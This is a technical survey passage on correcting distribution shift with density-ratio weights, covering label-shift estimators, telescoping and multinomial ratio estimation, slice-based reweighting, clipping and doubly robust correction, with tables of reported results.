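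A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the network's raw scores by one constant, which can leave the predicted probabilities of some classes too high on average. Alexandari and colleagues therefore added a separate constant for each class, a method they call bias-corrected temperature scaling. Even with calibration, EM correction can make results worse, as it did for the language-model judges in a later case.

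### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

On MNIST, Lipton and colleagues compared BBSE with a version of kernel mean matching for label shift. BBSE's error fell faster as the data grew, and kernel mean matching became too slow beyond about 8,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, they could compare BBSE only with unweighted training.

Alexandari and colleagues compared BBSE with EM, using 8,000 held-out and 8,000 deployment images. For CIFAR-10 they drew the deployment class shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how uneven the shares are. For MNIST they made one digit 90% of the deployment images, which gives that digit a weight of about 9. The table shows the typical error in a weight (the square root of the median mean squared error).

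| Method | CIFAR-10, extreme shift | CIFAR-10, mild shift | MNIST, one digit at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBSE, predicted classes | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.078 |
| BBSE, output probabilities | 0.030 | 0.022 | 0.055 |
| EM, uncalibrated | 0.089 | 0.024 | 0.056 |
| EM, temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| EM, bias-corrected scaling | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.017 |

The choice of method hardly mattered for mild shifts. For the extreme CIFAR-10 shift, EM was the worst method without good calibration and the best with it. Correcting the outputs with bias-corrected EM raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 5.8 percentage points under the extreme shift and by 0.8 points under the mild one. Alexandari and colleagues did not retrain any networks with BBSE weights, so their results don't show whether retraining or correcting the outputs gives the more accurate classifier.

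Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, first estimate the class shares from the classifier's most confident predictions. They then go through the remaining inputs in order of confidence, correcting each one's probabilities with the current shares and adding its most likely class to the count. With 4,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images and good calibration, the method's mean squared error was less than half of EM's under mild shifts but only 7% lower under extreme ones. Counting the classifier's predictions without correcting for its errors did far worse than either method under extreme shifts.

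Better weights did not reliably give better classifiers. When Zhang and colleagues corrected the output probabilities, accuracy rose slightly under extreme shifts, but average recall (the share of each class that the classifier finds, averaged over classes) dropped markedly. For milder shifts, the change in accuracy was not significant. Recall fell because the weights are designed to minimize the average loss in deployment, to which a rare class contributes little. A developer who cares equally about every class should therefore not use them unmodified.

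The two papers also disagree on how to estimate the training share of each class, which EM needs. Alexandari and colleagues recommend averaging the classifier's output probabilities rather than counting labels, because counting can bias EM even when nothing has shifted. Zhang and colleagues got better results from counting labels, particularly with poorly calibrated classifiers.

### When the inputs given the labels also change

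Suppose that the prevalence of pneumonia stays at 10%, but a new X-ray machine raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 15%. Positive predictions rise from 13.5% to 22.5%, and the test detects a change. BBSE still uses the old false-positive rate of 5%, so it estimates a prevalence of 20.6% and gives pneumonia patients a weight of 2.06. The correct weight is 1, so the correction makes the classifier predict pneumonia even more often when it already raises too many false alarms.

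This mistake is undetectable from the prediction rates, because in this example any share of positive predictions between 5% and 90% is consistent with some prevalence. Lipton and colleagues suggest comparing the weighted training inputs with the deployment inputs, which should match apart from sampling error if label shift holds.

Real changes in prevalence often come with other changes. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COVID-19, where treatments, patients' ages and the virus itself changed along with the share of positive cases. Li and colleagues tested real driving images, with Singapore as the training population and Boston as the deployment population. Even when they used the true class ratios, the label sets contained the correct answer less than 90% of the time. Using their confidence ranges for the ratios kept this above 90%, partly because wide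 ranges compensate for some of the effect of the other changes. This protection shrinks as the sample grows and the ranges narrow.

The correction can still help when label shift holds only roughly. Garg and colleagues built 560 pairs of training and deployment datasets from images, text and tables. Within each pair, the distribution of inputs in each class changed naturally, and the class shares changed by a controlled amount. They estimated the deployment class shares and used them to correct the outputs of models trained with various adaptation methods. The correction was usually worthwhile when the class shares changed a lot. When they changed little or not at all, it generally made no difference, and on images it slightly hurt three of the methods. These results support Lipton and colleagues' advice to check for a shift before correcting.

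### Continuous labels

When the label is a number, such as a house price or a blood pressure, w(y) is a function again. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, start from the identity

q(x)/p(x) = ∫ w(y) p(y|x) dy

The ratio for an input is the average of w over the labels that the input could have. With two classes, for example, positive predictions became 0.30/0.135 = 2.22 times as common, which is 67% of 2.94 plus 33% of 0.78. With a continuous label, averaging smooths out the details of w. Recovering them means undoing the smoothing, which makes the equation ill-posed, so tiny errors in the data can cause huge errors in the solution.

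For example, let y follow a standard normal distribution in training, let x be y plus independent standard normal noise, and let the weights be w(y) = 1 + 0.5·cos(6y), which range from 0.5 to 1.5. Given x, the label has variance ½, so averaging w(y) over the label multiplies the amplitude of the cosine term by exp(−9). The ratio of the input densities then differs from 1 by at most about 0.00006. With any ordinary amount of data, a developer could not detect this shift from the inputs or estimate the weights that correct it.

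Liu and Guo's estimator looks for a function w(y) that makes the weighted training inputs match the deployment inputs, as in kernel mean matching, and penalizes complicated functions. It then sets negative values to zero. They proved that the error, measured in a norm that also penalizes roughness, shrinks at least as fast as

n^(−ι/(2ι + 2))

where n is the number of labelled training examples, and also of unlabelled deployment inputs. The exponent ι is larger when w varies mainly in ways that the inputs can reveal. At ι = 1 the error shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Earlier methods for continuous labels had no such rate with the settings tuned to the sample size.

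Liu and Guo also worked out how much data is needed to keep errors in the weights from slowing the convergence of the regression model trained with them. At ι = 1, the sample for estimating the weights must grow with the square of the sample for fitting the model, so fitting the model on 1,000 examples would require roughly a million for the weights. They acknowledge that this is demanding, because both samples must be labeled.

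## Case: distributions too far apart for one classifier

A domain classifier can separate two samples perfectly and still give badly wrong weights. Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021), in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, show why with two normal distributions. The training inputs follow N(−m, 1) and the deployment inputs follow N(m, 1), so w(x) = exp(2mx). Logistic regression again has the right form because it models the log odds as a + bx, and with samples of equal size the correct values are a = 0 and b = 2m.

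Suppose m = 4 and the developer has 1,000 inputs from each population. More than 99% of the time, every training input lies to the left of every deployment input, so a threshold between them classifies all 2,000 correctly. Increasing the slope b around that threshold moves every predicted probability closer to the correct label, so the logistic loss keeps falling as b goes to infinity, although the true slope is 8.

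All of these slopes give 100% accuracy, but they produce very different weights. At the true slope, a training input at −3 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one at −4, and at a slope of 16 it gets about 9 million times the weight. The loss is of little use for choosing between the slopes, because at the true slope it already averages only about 0.0001 per example, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

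Only inputs from the region between the curves can determine the slope, and they are rare. Choi and colleagues calculate that all n deployment inputs lie above zero with probability at least 1 − n·exp(−m²/2). For a good chance that at least one lies below zero, n must therefore be at least on the order of exp(m²/2), which is about 3,000 at m = 4 and 80 trillion at m = 8.

The estimate can be poor even when the samples overlap. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes, 2022) compares a standard normal distribution in ten dimensions with a wider one with the same centre, using a classifier that has one adjustable parameter. As the second distribution widens, the logistic loss becomes flatter around its minimum, so sampling noise can move the minimum a long way.

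### The density chasm

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann named this problem the density chasm in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020). They measured the gap by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log w over deployment inputs, in nats if the logarithm is natural. In their experiments, a single classifier typically worked well when the divergence was less than about 20 nats and was often severely inaccurate above that.

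They also built an example in which the finite sample was the only possible source of error. The training distribution has standard deviation 1, and the deployment distribution has the same centre but standard deviation 0.000001. The model had the right form and one unknown parameter, and a grid search found the value with the lowest loss. With 10,000 inputs from each population, the estimate was still far off. Over the range of sample sizes they tried, the error fell only linearly as the sample grew exponentially. The divergence is only about 13 nats, so 20 nats is only a rough guide.

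A better optimizer doesn't solve this. Gutmann and colleagues describe a 2021 result that a modified gradient descent can cope with the flat loss for exponential families. But that only helps find the minimum, and in Rhodes and colleagues' example the minimum is in the wrong place.

### Telescoping: many small steps

Their remedy is to make the classification harder. They build a chain of intermediate distributions from p₀ = p, the training distribution, to p_k = q, the deployment distribution. A separate classifier estimates the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and the product gives the full ratio:

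w(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x) × p₂(x)/p₁(x) × … × p_k(x)/p_{k−1}(x)

Every intermediate density cancels, so nobody needs a formula for it. Samples are enough, and mixing the two datasets provides them. For continuous data, Rhodes and colleagues pair a random training input x with a random deployment input x′ and compute

a·x + √(1 − a²)·x′

with a falling from 1 to 0 along the chain. For discrete data, they replace the features of x with those of x′, one group at a time.

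For two bell curves 6.3 units apart, the divergence is 20 nats and the best classifier is right 99.9% of the time. The mixing formula produces bell curves of the same width between them. If ten steps of 0.63 units cover the distance, each has a divergence of 0.2 nats and its best classifier is right only 62% of the time. The two samples in each step overlap heavily, so the data determine the slope.

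In the example with the very narrow deployment curve, telescoping gave a better estimate from 100 samples than a single classifier did from 100,000. On correlated normal variables in up to 320 dimensions, the single classifier became very inaccurate when the distributions were more than 20 nats apart, while telescoping stayed accurate up to about 80 nats.

Rhodes and colleagues also modelled the MNIST digits. They estimated the ratio of the digits' density to a known density p, then multiplied it by p to get a density for the digits. The table gives a conservative estimate of the fit in bits per dimension, where lower is better.

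| Starting density | Starting density alone | With one classifier | With telescoping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.01 | 1.99 | 1.35 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.40 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| Neural spline flow | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.09 |

The gain is largest for the Gaussian, which is furthest from the digits, and almost disappears when a neural network has already learned a good approximation. In the copula case, using between 5 and 30 intermediate distributions made little difference, but mixing raw pixels instead of the copula's transformed values worsened the result from 1.23 to 1.33.

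A theorem in *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) states that with the best choice of intermediate distributions, telescoping needs exponentially fewer samples than a single classifier. In practice, using few steps may leave neighbouring distributions too far apart, as *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) points out. More steps improve accuracy but take more computation, and according to *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025), they may still not bring neighbours close enough.

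### Classifiers used outside their training data

To compute w(x), a developer evaluates every classifier in the chain at the same x. In the ten-step example, the first classifier is trained on inputs centred at 0 and 0.63 but must be applied to deployment inputs near 6.3. A straight line extrapolates correctly there because the true log ratio is a straight line, but a neural network may not. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch but found no problem in their experiments, perhaps because their classifiers shared most of their parameters.

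*Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) showed that the estimate can fail when classifiers are applied to inputs unlike their training data. In its example, three intermediate distributions connect two narrow, well-separated bell curves, with one classifier for each adjacent pair. Each of the four classifiers was accurate on its own training distribution but not on inputs from the two original bell curves, so the product of their estimated ratios was wrong.

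Their alternative trains one classifier on all the distributions at once. Its classes are training, deployment and one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap with both. If the classes are equally common, the ratio follows from the class probabilities just as it does with two classes:

w(x) = (probability of deployment at x)/(probability of training at x)

The auxiliary data don't appear in this formula, but they give the classifier examples in the gap, where it would otherwise have none. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the estimate is correct wherever any of the distributions has data. This multinomial method doesn't need a chain of auxiliary distributions, and in one dimension a single heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution was enough.

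### Ratios in a learned feature space

Choi and colleagues trained a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network, on the two datasets combined, so that it maps the mixture to a standard normal distribution. They then estimated the ratio from the transformed inputs. An invertible map rescales p and q by the same factor at each point, so the factor cancels in the ratio. The map may still make the ratio easier to learn.

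Srivastava and colleagues object that an invertible map cannot bring the distributions closer together, because it doesn't change the KL divergence between them. They compared the methods on normal distributions by computing the KL divergence, in nats, from each method's estimated ratio.

| Distributions | True value | One classifier | Telescoping | Invertible features | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
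| 1 dimension, means 3 apart | 200 | 22 | 136 | 15 | 203 |
| 1 dimension, means 4 apart | 356 | 20 | 208 | 14 | 360 |
| 40 dimensions, same means | 20 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 40 dimensions, different means | 100 | 29 | 34 | 14 | 120 |
| 320 dimensions, same means | 80 | 23 | 73 | 9 | 88 |
| 320 dimensions, different means | 240 | 25 | 100 | 11 | 217 |

The single classifier's estimate never exceeded 29 nats, whatever the true value. Invertible features gave a better estimate at 20 nats but a worse one at every larger divergence. This fits the results of Choi and colleagues, who found gains in examples with divergences of 9 and 17 nats. The multinomial method did best overall, although it overestimated one divergence by 20% and was no more accurate than telescoping in the fifth row.

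The multinomial classifier used quadratic functions, which have exactly the right form for normal distributions. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced the normal distributions with heavier-tailed ones or a mixture, its estimates stayed within about 10% of the true values. They give no error bounds and note that the choice of auxiliary distribution matters a great deal.

Few of these experiments used the weights to correct a shift. Choi and colleagues did so on a breast cancer dataset, after removing many benign cases from the training data. Kernel mean matching in the feature space gave the lowest error at nearly every setting of the final classifier. On two other datasets, neither feature-space nor ordinary KLIEP weights improved on unweighted training.

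### A continuous path

*Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification* (2021) takes telescoping to its limit, with infinitely many intermediate distributions p_t as t goes from 0 to 1. The product of ratios becomes an integral:

log w(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂/∂t log p_t(x) dt

The function inside the integral is called the time score. If the path moves the mean of a standard normal distribution from 0 to μ at constant speed, the time score is μ(x − tμ), and integrating it over t from 0 to 1 gives μx − μ²/2, the exact log ratio. With real data, a single network learns the time score as a function of x and t, so each step doesn't need its own classifier.

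Training that network was slow at first because the loss contained a derivative of the network's own output. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (Yu, Klami and colleagues, 2025) removed this derivative. When the path starts from a normal distribution, its density given a particular endpoint x′ is also normal, so there is a formula for the time score of that conditional density. The network learns to predict this conditional score from x and t alone. Because it is trained by least squares, it predicts the average score over all endpoints that could have led to x, which is the time score needed.

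On MNIST, this cut the time per training step from 347 to 58 milliseconds and improved the fit from 1.30 to 1.26 bits per dimension. Yu and colleagues warn that bits-per-dimension figures can be misleading because an estimated density may not integrate to 1.

They also proved a bound on the error of the resulting density. One part of the bound comes from replacing the integral with a finite sum, and it shrinks as the number of terms grows. The other part is the time score's error at every t, averaged over inputs from the end of the path. But training minimizes the error at each t on inputs from p_t, so the mismatch from telescoping remains.

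In theory every path gives the same ratio, but in practice the estimates depend on the path. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) learns a path that reduces their variance. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces the numerical integration with a single, partly analytic step to reduce computation.

*Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how precisely one can estimate the average of log w over a population from N samples of it, even with exact knowledge of both densities. If a method's 99% confidence intervals are valid for every population, then at least 92% of the time the interval is at least 2S/N wide, where S is the mean of the KL divergences in the two directions. With S = 200 nats and 100 samples, that means an interval at least 4 nats wide. Intermediate distributions can make training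 easier, but they don't change this bound.

### Moving inputs instead of weighting them

Liu (2026), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields*, uses one convex fit to estimate both the ratio and a rule for moving inputs from p towards q. The method needs samples from q and the gradient of log p, which some generative models can supply.

In one experiment, a neural network generated plausible values for a simulator's ten parameters, given an observation. Liu then changed the prior distribution of the parameters. A classifier could tell the uncorrected network's output from the correct distribution 72% of the time, where 50% would be ideal. Weighting the output by a domain classifier's odds and resampling it made this worse, at 82%. Moving the output reduced it to 52%, close to the 51% from retraining on new simulations. Moving the output worked less well when the new prior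 had two separate peaks, because small movements do not easily carry output from one peak to the other.

Movement suits generated samples better than labelled training data. If a developer moves a labelled input, its old label may no longer be correct.

### Why accurate weights can still be useless

A better estimate of w doesn't improve the overlap between p and q. For any two distributions, E_p[w²] equals the average of w over deployment inputs, which is at least the exponential of the average of log w over the same inputs. That average of log w is the KL divergence, so the effective share of the training sample cannot exceed exp(−KL divergence). At 20 nats, this limit is one in 485 million.

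For bell curves of equal width, the share is even smaller, at exp(−μ²). At 20 nats, μ² is 40, so matching one deployment example would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ training examples, even with exact weights. The weights become useless long before a single classifier fails. At μ = 3, where 10,000 training examples were nominally worth one, the divergence is only 4.5 nats.

None of these estimators makes up for a shortage of labeled training examples where the deployment inputs fall. An invertible map doesn't change any training example's weight, and the intermediate distributions fill the gap with unlabeled inputs. In the example with the very narrow deployment curve, telescoping with only 100 samples beats a single classifier with 100,000. But even with exact weights, 100,000 training examples would have an effective sample size of 0.14.

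## Case: reweighting on a few chosen features

A developer who can't improve the overlap between p and q can still reduce variance by accepting some bias, for example by weighting on a few features instead of the whole input. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method of this kind for estimating a fixed model's accuracy in deployment.

The user writes slicing functions, each of which returns yes or no for one property of an input, such as whether a photograph is blurry or a review contains the word "not". The method then estimates the density ratio from these outputs alone. Pollsters do something similar when they reweight respondents to match the electorate.

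One experiment trained a network to classify face photographs from the CelebA dataset as male or female. Only 1% of the labelled photographs were blurry, against 30% in deployment. With blurriness as the only slice, blurry photographs get a weight of 0.30/0.01 = 30 and sharp ones 0.70/0.99 = 0.71. The network was right on 91% of blurry photographs and 97.5% of sharp ones, so the weighted accuracy is 0.3 × 91% + 0.7 × 97.5%, or about 95.6%. This matched the true accuracy in deployment, while the unweighted estimate was 97.4%. Reweighting reduces the effective sample size to about a tenth of the actual one.

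### When a few features are enough

Let g be the list of answers for an input. Weighting by q(g)/p(g) gives

weighted average loss = Σ q(g) × (average training loss among inputs with answers g)

The true deployment loss has the same form, except that the last factor is the average loss in deployment. The estimate is therefore correct if inputs with the same answers have the same average loss in both populations. Every combination of answers that occurs in deployment must also occur in training.

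Chen and colleagues show that, under covariate shift, it is enough to weight on every property that both shifts and matters for the labels or the model's errors. The slices can leave out anything that stays the same, and anything that shifts but is irrelevant once the other properties are known. Leaving out irrelevant shifts can make correction possible when weighting on every feature would fail. In their example, one feature follows different but overlapping bell curves in training and deployment, while an irrelevant one is always positive in training and always negative in deployment. The density ratio over both features is 0 for every training input, but weighting on the first feature alone works.

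The danger is leaving out a shift that matters, which biases the estimate however much data there is. Misjudging how reliable the slices are also causes a bias that more data doesn't reduce. Only the sampling error shrinks as n grows, like the largest weight divided by √n.

The same answers can be used to detect a shift. If 1% of photographs are normally blurry, the chance of finding two or more among 20 is 1.7%. If the share has risen to 30%, the chance is over 99%. But a test on the slices misses the same shifts that the weights fail to correct, because a change that doesn't affect the answers leaves the estimated ratio at 1.

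### The algorithm

1. Split the labelled examples in half, and compute the answers for all examples, coded as 1 or −1.
2. List the features φ(g), which are the answers themselves and the product of each pair of slices that the user considers correlated. Each slice may belong to at most one pair.
3. Using one half and the unlabelled deployment inputs, fit the ratio ŵ(g) to these features with the exponential version of KLIEP by Tsuboi and colleagues.
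4. Average the weighted loss over the other half.

With eight slices, step 3 fits at most 12 coefficients, however large the original inputs are.

Slices can be wrong. For example, a search for the word "man" can miss a comment about men. The user can supply a table for each slice that gives, for each answer the slice can return, the probability that the property is actually present. The fit then averages over the possible true values. A slice may also abstain on some inputs.

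### Results against weighting on full inputs

Chen and colleagues compared the method with ratios estimated from full feature representations. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or not, and its slices record which of eight identity groups a comment mentions. SNLI and MNLI contain pairs of sentences, and the task is to predict whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. MNLI's sentences come from more varied sources. The table gives the average error in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

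| Task | No weights | Domain classifier | Kernel mean matching | uLSIF | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (ResNet-50) | 1.74 | 0.53 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| CivilComments | 1.62 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| SNLI to MNLI, three answers | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| SNLI to MNLI, two answers | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

The first two tasks favour slices, because the researchers created the shifts by changing the shares of the same groups that the slices identify. The domain classifier still did better on CivilComments. Replacing the annotated groups with simple keyword searches did not worsen the result on that task, where the error was 0.10 points.

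The move from SNLI to MNLI is a harder test because nobody knew exactly what had changed. The slices were based only on the model's answer and its uncertainty. Across eight models, the largest error with three possible answers was 5.9 points, compared with 14.6 for the best alternative. The average errors are less conclusive because their confidence intervals overlap.

In another experiment, the error depended heavily on the choice of slices. The deployment data came from HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first. In half of these pairs the first sentence doesn't imply the second, but in SNLI that is true of only 1.7% of pairs with such overlap. The researchers added 1% of HANS to the training population so that there were some HANS examples to reweight. A single slice for word overlap left an error of 16.9 points. Adding slices for negation, sentence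 structure and model uncertainty reduced it to 5.9. A domain classifier on the full text had an error of only 1.2 because it identified the added HANS examples perfectly. Using its prediction as one more slice reduced the error to 0.6.

Slices based on uncertainty alone also worked fairly well for models trained on film reviews. The average error was 0.2 points on Amazon reviews and 4.7 on tweets, where accuracy fell by as much as 23 points.

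### Self-normalising, flattening and clipping

A developer can also keep all the features and make the weights less extreme. For the normal distributions p = N(0, 1) and q = N(2, 1), the weights are w(x) = exp(2x − 2) and the effective sample size is 1.8% of the actual sample size.

Self-normalising divides the weighted sum of losses by Σw instead of n. With 100 training examples, the average weight has a standard deviation of 0.73, so without this step a model that is always wrong could easily get an estimated error rate of 50% or 170%. After self-normalising, the estimate is exactly 100%. The step leaves the effective sample size unchanged and adds only a small bias, which disappears as n grows.

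Self-normalising doesn't always reduce the noise, though. For model B, which errs when x is above 3, it makes 10,000 training examples worth 41 labelled deployment examples, up from 29. But for model A, which errs when x is below 1, their worth falls from about 27,500 labelled deployment examples to about 940. Model A's errors occur where the weights are small and steady, and dividing by Σw adds noise from the large weights elsewhere.

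Flattening replaces w with w^γ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Here

p(x)·w(x)^γ is proportional to exp(−(x − 2γ)²/2)

so the weighted data follow N(2γ, 1), and the effective share is exp(−4γ²). At γ = 0.5, the share rises to 37%, but the data represent N(1, 1), which corrects only half of the shift.

Clipping the weights at 10 reduces the weight of every input with x above 2.15. Only 1.6% of training inputs lie in this region, but 44% of deployment inputs do. After clipping, the weights average 0.72 over all training inputs, and once they are self-normalised, the region receives 22% of the total weight instead of 44%. The effective sample size is 15% of the training sample.

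The size of this bias depends on where the model errs. Both models have a true deployment error of 15.9%, but in large samples their self-normalised estimates would be as follows.

| Weights | Effective share | Estimated error, model A | Estimated error, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84.1% | 0.1% |
| Flattened, γ = 0.5 | 37% | 50.0% | 2.3% |
| Clipped at 10 | 15% | 22.1% | 1.9% |
| Full ratio | 1.8% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

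A developer who used clipped weights to choose between the models would prefer B by a wide margin, although the two are equally good. The relative density ratio is a compromise similar to clipping. Chen and colleagues remark that clipping and self-normalising reduce the variance without dealing with its cause.

### Doubly robust correction

Suppose the developer also fits an outcome model m(x), which predicts the loss from the input. Averaging m(x) over the deployment inputs gives an estimate that needs no weights, but any error in m biases it. Doubly robust correction uses the weights to remove that bias:

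estimate = deployment average of m(x) + training average of ŵ(x)·(ℓ − m(x))

Let m₀(x) be the true average loss at x. If ŵ and m come from separate data, the bias of the estimate is

training average of (ŵ(x) − w(x))·(m₀(x) − m(x))

This is zero if either the weights or the outcome model is right, hence the name. If both are slightly wrong, their errors multiply.

In the hospital example, suppose the developer gives older patients a weight of 1.5 instead of 2.5, and the outcome model predicts an error rate of 25% for them instead of 30%. The weights alone give an estimated deployment error of 13%, and the outcome model alone gives 16.5%. The doubly robust estimate is 16.5% + 0.2 × 1.5 × 5% = 18%, which is closer to the true 19% than either.

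The correction also reduces variance, because the large weights multiply only the outcome model's errors. It helps most when training data exist across the deployment region and both the weights and the outcome model are reasonably accurate. With poor overlap, the weights are unstable and the outcome model has to extrapolate, so both can be badly wrong. *Causal Record Linkage* (2026) describes these weaknesses for estimates of treatment effects. In its simulations with a large covariate shift, weighting failed but the outcome model recovered the effect. This is a reason to try an outcome model when the weights are unusable, provided there are grounds to trust its extrapolation.

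Developers can use the same idea to train a model. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) analyses a method that first fits a pilot regression model, then subtracts a squared-error term from the weighted loss. This cancels the leading effect of errors in ŵ, so training remains stable even when the ratio estimate improves slowly. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) points out that many doubly robust methods assume a particular form for the weights or the regression function and can require a lot of computation. One method avoids assuming such a form by combining kernel mean matching with flexible regression, but it converges more slowly than the usual 1/√n rate.

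### Differences that need no correction

Doubly robust correction still assumes that the distribution of labels given inputs is fixed. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, consider populations that also differ in many small, unsystematic ways, such as referral habits at two hospitals. They model these differences as random changes, with no preferred direction, in how common each small group of inputs and labels is. Weights fitted to such changes capture noise in the inputs and do not correct the changes in the labels.

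Under this model, the difference between the two sample averages of any quantity with variance V has variance

(1/n_p + 1/n_q + δ²)·V

The first two terms come from ordinary sampling, and δ² measures the random differences between the populations. Because δ² is the same for every quantity, a developer can estimate it from the inputs, without deployment labels.

Suppose δ² = 0.004. For estimating a deployment average, 1,000 training examples are then as informative as 1/(0.001 + 0.004) = 200 deployment examples, and even unlimited training data are only as informative as 250. With a million examples on each side, the training and deployment averages would typically differ by about 45 times what sampling alone produces, so any reasonable test would report a shift, even though there is no systematic change for weights to correct.

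When all differences are random, Jin and Rothenhäusler use no weights. They fit an outcome model and average its predictions over both populations, giving the training population the share

(1/n_q)/(1/n_p + δ² + 1/n_q)

With 1,000 training and 200 deployment examples and δ² = 0.004, the share is one half. When some features also shift systematically, the method weights on those features only. It selects the features whose differences between training and deployment are too large for random variation to explain, then reduces the full ratio to the part that depends on them. As in Mandoline, the correction uses a few chosen features, but here the data can help choose them.

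They tested the methods by predicting average outcomes or treatment effects at one site from data at another. In a psychology replication project with 25 laboratories, the version without weights reduced the error by up to 40% compared with standard doubly robust correction. In a second collection of experiments, whose organizers had deliberately chosen varied groups of participants, weighting on selected features usually gave the lowest error, though the unweighted version came close. In predicting incomes in US states, both methods again beat the standard correction, but their 95% intervals missed the true value too often for several states, including California and New York.

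### How accurate the ratio must be

*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* works out how accurate the weights must be to estimate the deployment average of a bounded function to within about ε. The method discards training examples whose estimated weight exceeds a threshold B, chosen so that at most a fraction ε of deployment inputs have true weights above B/4. The resulting bias is at most of the order of

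B × (error in the estimate of p) + (error in the estimate of q) + ε

where the errors are total variation distances. An error in the training density therefore counts B times as much as one in the deployment density. If the first error is at most ε/B and the second at most ε, about B²/ε² labelled examples are enough. Dividing two estimated densities can then work after all, provided the estimate of p is good enough.

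For the bell curves two units apart and ε = 0.05, B is about 800. Ignoring constants, the method needs 250 million labelled examples and an estimate of p accurate to 0.00006. The paper also proves that no method can succeed with fewer than about B/ε examples, even given both densities. In this result, B is the level that a fraction 2ε of deployment inputs exceed, and the bound is about 1,900 examples. The gap between the two figures leaves room for better methods or better proofs.

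The guarantees require more data when the ratio comes from a domain classifier. If both densities belong to the same exponential family, the guarantee for logistic regression requires a number of examples that grows like ε⁻⁸, so halving the error ε takes 256 times as much data. The paper also finds that the standard guarantee for kernel mean matching is no better than a guarantee for learning the function directly and averaging its predictions over deployment inputs.

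### Ratios without a maximum

Recent theory replaces the assumption of a maximum weight with limits on how often large weights occur. Liu and colleagues assume that E_p[w^m] is finite for some m above 2. They estimate the relative density ratio, cap it, and convert it back into weights no greater than D. With n unlabelled inputs from each population and a relative ratio of smoothness ι, they set

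D = n^(2ι/(m(2ι + 1)))

and prove that the root-mean-square error of the weights shrinks at least as fast as

n^(−(ι/(2ι + 1))·(1 − 4/m))

This bound shrinks with more data only if m is above 4. At ι = 1 and m = 8, halving it takes 64 times as much data. If every moment is finite, that factor can come arbitrarily close to 8. The constants can be very large, though, because they include the square root of E_p[w^m]. At m = 8, this square root is about 200 for the weights −log x but about 2 × 10²⁴ for bell curves two units apart. The formula for D describes how the cap should grow, but it isn't a practical rule for choosing the cap.

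If all moments are finite and the number of unlabelled inputs grows like the number of labelled examples to the power 1 + 1/(2ι), the regression model trained with these weights converges at nearly the best possible rate. When ι = 1, this means on the order of a million unlabelled inputs for 10,000 labelled examples.

Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, assume instead that the chance of a training weight exceeding t falls at least exponentially with t. This lets them cap their neural network's output at (log n)^(1+κ), with κ between 0 and 1, instead of at a power of n. For n = 10,000 examples, the cap is between 9 and 85. If the ratio is defined in d dimensions, has smoothness β and grows no faster than a polynomial, the squared error shrinks at the same rate as for Holzmann and Meister's estimator, n^(−2β/(2β + d)), apart from a factor of at least (log n)⁸.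 That factor is about 50 million at n = 10,000. Two bell curves that differ only in their means don't satisfy the assumption, because their weights grow exponentially with x.

Liu and Guo (2026), in *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation*, estimate log w with boosted decision trees. They obtain a nearly optimal rate under conditions on tails and smoothness, assuming that each round of boosting makes enough progress. Their guarantee applies to the trees the algorithm produces, whereas many others apply to a best fit that training may not find.

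### When training needs no weights

Xu and colleagues also ask when a developer can skip the weights. If w never exceeds B, a model's expected squared error in deployment is at most B times its error in training, so an unweighted model converges as fast in deployment as it does in training. With exponential tails, the extra factor is only of order log n. For bell curves it is larger but still grows more slowly than any power of n. These results are useful only when the model is flexible enough to approach the true relation between inputs and labels, much like Shimodaira's well-specified case.

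In their simulation, five features followed gamma distributions that shifted between training and deployment, giving an effective share of one sixth. The researchers trained neural networks without weights, with weights from an estimated ratio, and with weights from the true ratio. The table gives the mean squared error in deployment, averaged over 100 runs.

| Noise in labels | Training examples | No weights | Estimated ratio | True ratio |
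|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 0.62 | 2.08 | 0.82 |
| Low | 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| High | 500 | 2.00 | 3.69 | 2.44 |
| High | 3,000 | 0.48 | 1.34 | 0.85 |

Training without weights did best in all 18 combinations of noise and sample size, better even than training with the exact weights. The ratio estimated with only 500 deployment inputs did worst. Xu and colleagues caution that this won't hold for every method. In some known cases, an unweighted model fitted with one constrained form of kernel regression converges more slowly in deployment than in training.

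## Case: deep networks that ignore their weights

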